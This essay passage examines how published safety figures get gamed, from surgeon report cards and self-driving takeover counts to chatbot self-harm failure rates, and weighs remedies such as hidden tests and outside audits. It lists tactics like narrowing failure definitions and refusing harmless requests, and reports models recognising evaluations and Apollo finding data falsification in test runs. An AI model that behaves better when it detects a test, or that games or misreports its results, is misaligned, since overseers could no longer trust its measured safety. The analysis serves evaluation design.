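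*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in these two states with those in the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994. It measured illness by how much hospital care patients had needed in the previous year. After publication began, this measure fell by 3.74% to 5.30% among bypass patients relative to other states, but it didn't fall among heart attack patients in general. So surgeons were operating on healthier people, though the population at risk hadn't become healthier. In an earlier survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the published figures had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

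Among sicker heart attack patients, the share readmitted to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. One benefit was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that publication had left patients worse off overall, at least in the short run.

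Suppose a surgeon has 100 candidates for an operation. Eighty have a 1% chance of dying if they have it. The other 20 are sicker, with a 10% chance of dying if they have it and a 20% chance if they don't.

| | Surgeon operates on everyone | Surgeon turns away the sickest 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths after surgery | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected deaths among those turned away | 0 | 4 |
| Published death rate | 2.8% | 1% |
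| Expected deaths among all 100 | 2.8 | 4.8 |

Adjusting for how sick patients are should remove the reward for turning the sickest away, but the state can adjust only for what it can observe. A surgeon may notice that one patient with diabetes is much frailer than another who looks the same in the records. Surgeons also do few enough operations that two or three unlucky deaths can ruin a reputation. A cautious surgeon may therefore avoid risky patients even if the adjustment is right on average.

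Some earlier studies of New York found dramatic improvements in care, but they included only people who had surgery. A chatbot audit could have the same flaw if a developer programmed its chatbot to end any conversation that mentioned suicide. The chatbot would give very few unsafe replies, and the audit would show the harm only if it also counted the people who were cut off.

### Counting when drivers took over

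In 2014, California began requiring companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how often a test driver took control because the technology had failed or safety required it. But the companies had considerable freedom to decide which takeovers counted.

In 2018, Waymo reported 0.09 takeovers per 1,000 miles and Apple reported 871.65. Waymo (2019) publicised its figure as a 50% reduction. Apple wrote to the state that it had counted cautiously and expected its future reports to focus on "Important Disengagements", according to AppleInsider's *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage for safety more frequently by design*. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019), Apple's cars had gone 1.1 miles between takeovers when all of them were counted and 2,005 miles when only the important ones were, so the change in definition made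 the same year of driving look about 1,800 times better.

Apple's reported distance between takeovers rose to 118 miles in 2019 and 145 miles in 2020, according to Fortune (2021). Its cars drove less than a tenth as far in 2019 as in 2018. Better software, easier routes or a narrower definition of a takeover could each have contributed to the improvement, and the rate alone can't show how much of it was real. Apple had been open about its plans, so this wasn't like Volkswagen's deception.

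Publishing how often test drivers take over from self-driving cars could also make testing more dangerous if it encouraged drivers to wait longer before taking control. California's Department of Motor Vehicles warned in an announcement, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", though journalists had used takeover rates to compare companies for years.

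In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles dropped the takeover reports. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that companies must now report system failures, total miles and the times a driverless car gets stuck in traffic. During testing, they must also report hard braking on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more. Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. This leaves companies much less room for interpretation, but they could still program their cars to brake just below the threshold.

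### How to lower a chatbot's failure rate

A chatbot developer would have several ways to lower its published rate.

| What the developer could do | Why the rate would fall |
|---|---|
| Refuse more harmless requests | The chatbot also refuses more harmful ones |
| Train on the test | The chatbot does better on those prompts than on similar ones |
| Narrow the definition of failure | Some bad replies no longer count |
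| Pick a lenient grader | The same replies get better marks |
| Add harmless conversations to the denominator | The same failures become a smaller share |
| Detect fewer conversations with people at risk | Nobody counts the failures in the rest |

Refusing more requests can make a chatbot safer in one respect, but it also makes the service worse for users. The last two changes don't help anyone. The invented chatbot, for example, has 1,500 conversations a month in which someone is at risk of suicide, and 15 of them go wrong. Suppose that in 1,000 of these conversations the user says outright that they want to die, and 4 go wrong. In the other 500 the user only hints at it, and 11 go wrong.

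| What the developer counts | Failures | Conversations | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at risk | 15 | 1,500 | 1% |
| Only people who say it outright | 4 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| Everyone at risk, plus 1,500 conversations about suicide in novels or the news | 15 | 3,000 | 0.5% |
| People who say it outright, plus the 1,500 about novels or the news | 4 | 2,500 | 0.16% |

The rate falls by 84%, but the same 15 people still get unsafe replies. The developer could defend both changes, because a stricter detector produces fewer false alarms and a conversation about a suicide in a novel is still about suicide. Outsiders would struggle to prove that the developer had made either change to improve its figures.

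There is some evidence on training to the test. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which some models scored up to 16 percentage points higher on a public test than on new questions designed to match it. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because public tests end up in the text that developers collect for training.

A developer can also measure repeatedly and publish only the best result. Dave and colleagues describe how Meta privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If the invented chatbot's true failure rate is 1% and its developer grades ten separate samples of 1,500 conversations, the lowest result will be about 0.6% on average. Publishing only that figure would be misleading even if every conversation in the sample were graded correctly.

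Definitions and graders also change for legitimate reasons. OpenAI warned that its October 2025 estimates might not be comparable with later ones. It also said that conversations with people in distress are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI says that its policies, graders and test data change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare the new scores with those in older cards. To allow a comparison, it publishes current scores for earlier models next to Astra's. But those scores may come from updated versions, so they don't necessarily show how the earlier models performed at launch.

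Companies sometimes correct for flaws in a test that would have raised their own scores. On HealthBench Professional, which tests chatbots' answers to clinicians, a longer answer can earn more points just because it includes more material. OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowered Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7. A self-harm test could need a similar correction if a chatbot could pass by adding a hotline number to every reply.

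### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently in a test because it detects that it is being tested, even if no engineer intended this. Researchers look for signs of such detection in the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

When OpenAI simulated its staff's coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share was 0.76% in the real tasks, which several models had carried out. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest.

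A published failure rate could be considerably too low if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 40% of test conversations as tests and never fails in them, but fails in 5% of the rest. Its failure rate on the test is 3%. If conversations with real users never look like tests, the real failure rate is 5%.

Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does, though. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all the tasks. Astra's better result therefore doesn't seem to depend on recognising tests. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's underlying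 tendencies, because the model so often showed awareness of being tested and the testing period had been short.

OpenAI says that tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded can be treated much like tests it saw during training. Written reasoning may also understate how often a model recognises tests, since it can recognise one without writing that down, and OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol does. These figures come from tests of Astra as an agent that carries out tasks, so they don't show how often it would recognise a simulated conversation about suicide.

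### A simulated market for AI tests

Nobody can compare the same AI market with and without a disclosure law to see how much gaming the law causes. Dave and colleagues built a simulation to study such questions in October 2026. It includes six AI companies, 51 groups of customers, a regulator, investors and a news outlet. In some runs, language models made the strategic decisions of the companies, regulator and investors over 40 simulated months.

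The study didn't test whether mandated disclosure reduces gaming. It leaves for future research whether companies would change their behaviour or just present themselves better. When the simulated regulator demands safety disclosures, the company communicates more about safety and its research becomes 5% less efficient. The researchers fixed these direct effects in advance, so the simulation isn't evidence for or against a mandate.

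The study did test hiding the content of tests from the companies. Switching from public to hidden tests narrowed the gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction on 10 of 13 tests, but widened it on the other three. In one of those three, a test of clinical reasoning, the public version mostly rewarded medical knowledge, while the hidden version gave more credit for general reasoning. The companies had invested heavily in general reasoning, so scores rose although users were no better served. Because the researchers chose how the hidden tests would differ from the public ones, the number of tests that got worse is little evidence of what would happen in real markets. But the result does show that scores on a hidden test can still be a poor guide to users' satisfaction.

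### Remedies and their limits

**Hidden and changing tests.** A developer can't train on prompts it has never seen. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) recommends disclosing how a test was made, who made it, when they last updated it and how they checked that it hadn't leaked into training data, without necessarily publishing the current questions. But a regulator that runs a hidden test on a developer's servers also sends the developer the prompts, so it needs new ones each time. If the new prompts are easier, every chatbot will appear to improve. Running the old and new prompts on the same chatbot in the same week would show how much of the change came from the test. These measures wouldn't stop a model from recognising a test.

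**Outside sampling of real conversations** deals best with test recognition and with cheating like Volkswagen's, because there is no test to detect. But the auditor has to sample from all the chatbot's traffic. If the developer handed over only its list of 1,000 people who had said outright that they wanted to die, an honest auditor would confirm the misleading 0.4%. The auditor needs its own way of finding people at risk. It should also choose the dates without warning, so that the developer can't tighten its safeguards just for those dates.

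Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures instead of only checking the company's. Auditors can be lenient too, so the proposal includes standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a favourable one, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the AI industry. Because chatbots change so often, Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

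If developers had to report false refusals alongside failures, readers could see when one had halved its failure rate by refusing a third of harmless questions. For self-harm, developers should also report how often the chatbot refused or ended a conversation with someone at risk, which is the closest equivalent to a surgeon turning away a sick patient. Someone independent should choose the harmless questions, because a developer could pick ones that are unusually easy to recognise as harmless. Readers would still have to decide how many false refusals are worth one prevented failure.

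A developer that changes how it measures failures can recalculate its old figures to check whether its chatbot has improved. Suppose it reports a 1% failure rate in spring, narrows its definition of failure, and reports 0.5% in summer. If it regrades the spring conversations under the new definition and also gets 0.5%, the chatbot hasn't improved. This works well when only the definition or the grader has changed. If the detector has changed, the developer would have to run the new one on all the spring traffic, not just the conversations it had graded. That would require keeping far more private conversations for longer, so running both detectors side by side for a few weeks would usually be better.

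**Penalties for false reports.** A fine has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable even when discovery is unlikely. If a false figure is worth $50 million to a company and there is a 10% chance of discovery, a fine below $500 million leaves cheating profitable on average. The driverless-car company Cruise paid far less for its incomplete crash reports. Its penalty was $1.5 million, and it agreed to pay another $500,000 after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, according to a Justice Department announcement that Dave and colleagues cite. Losing its permit mattered much more. California revoked it after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash, and the company never regained permission to run cars without a human driver.

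Penalties wouldn't stop a developer from choosing a convenient definition that the law allows, as Apple could have done with its takeovers. Penalties could also discourage companies from admitting honest mistakes. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health scores after finding that it had set up the tests incorrectly, and recorded the correction in the system card. A disclosure law should punish companies that knowingly publish a false figure or refuse to fix one, but not those that find and correct their own errors.
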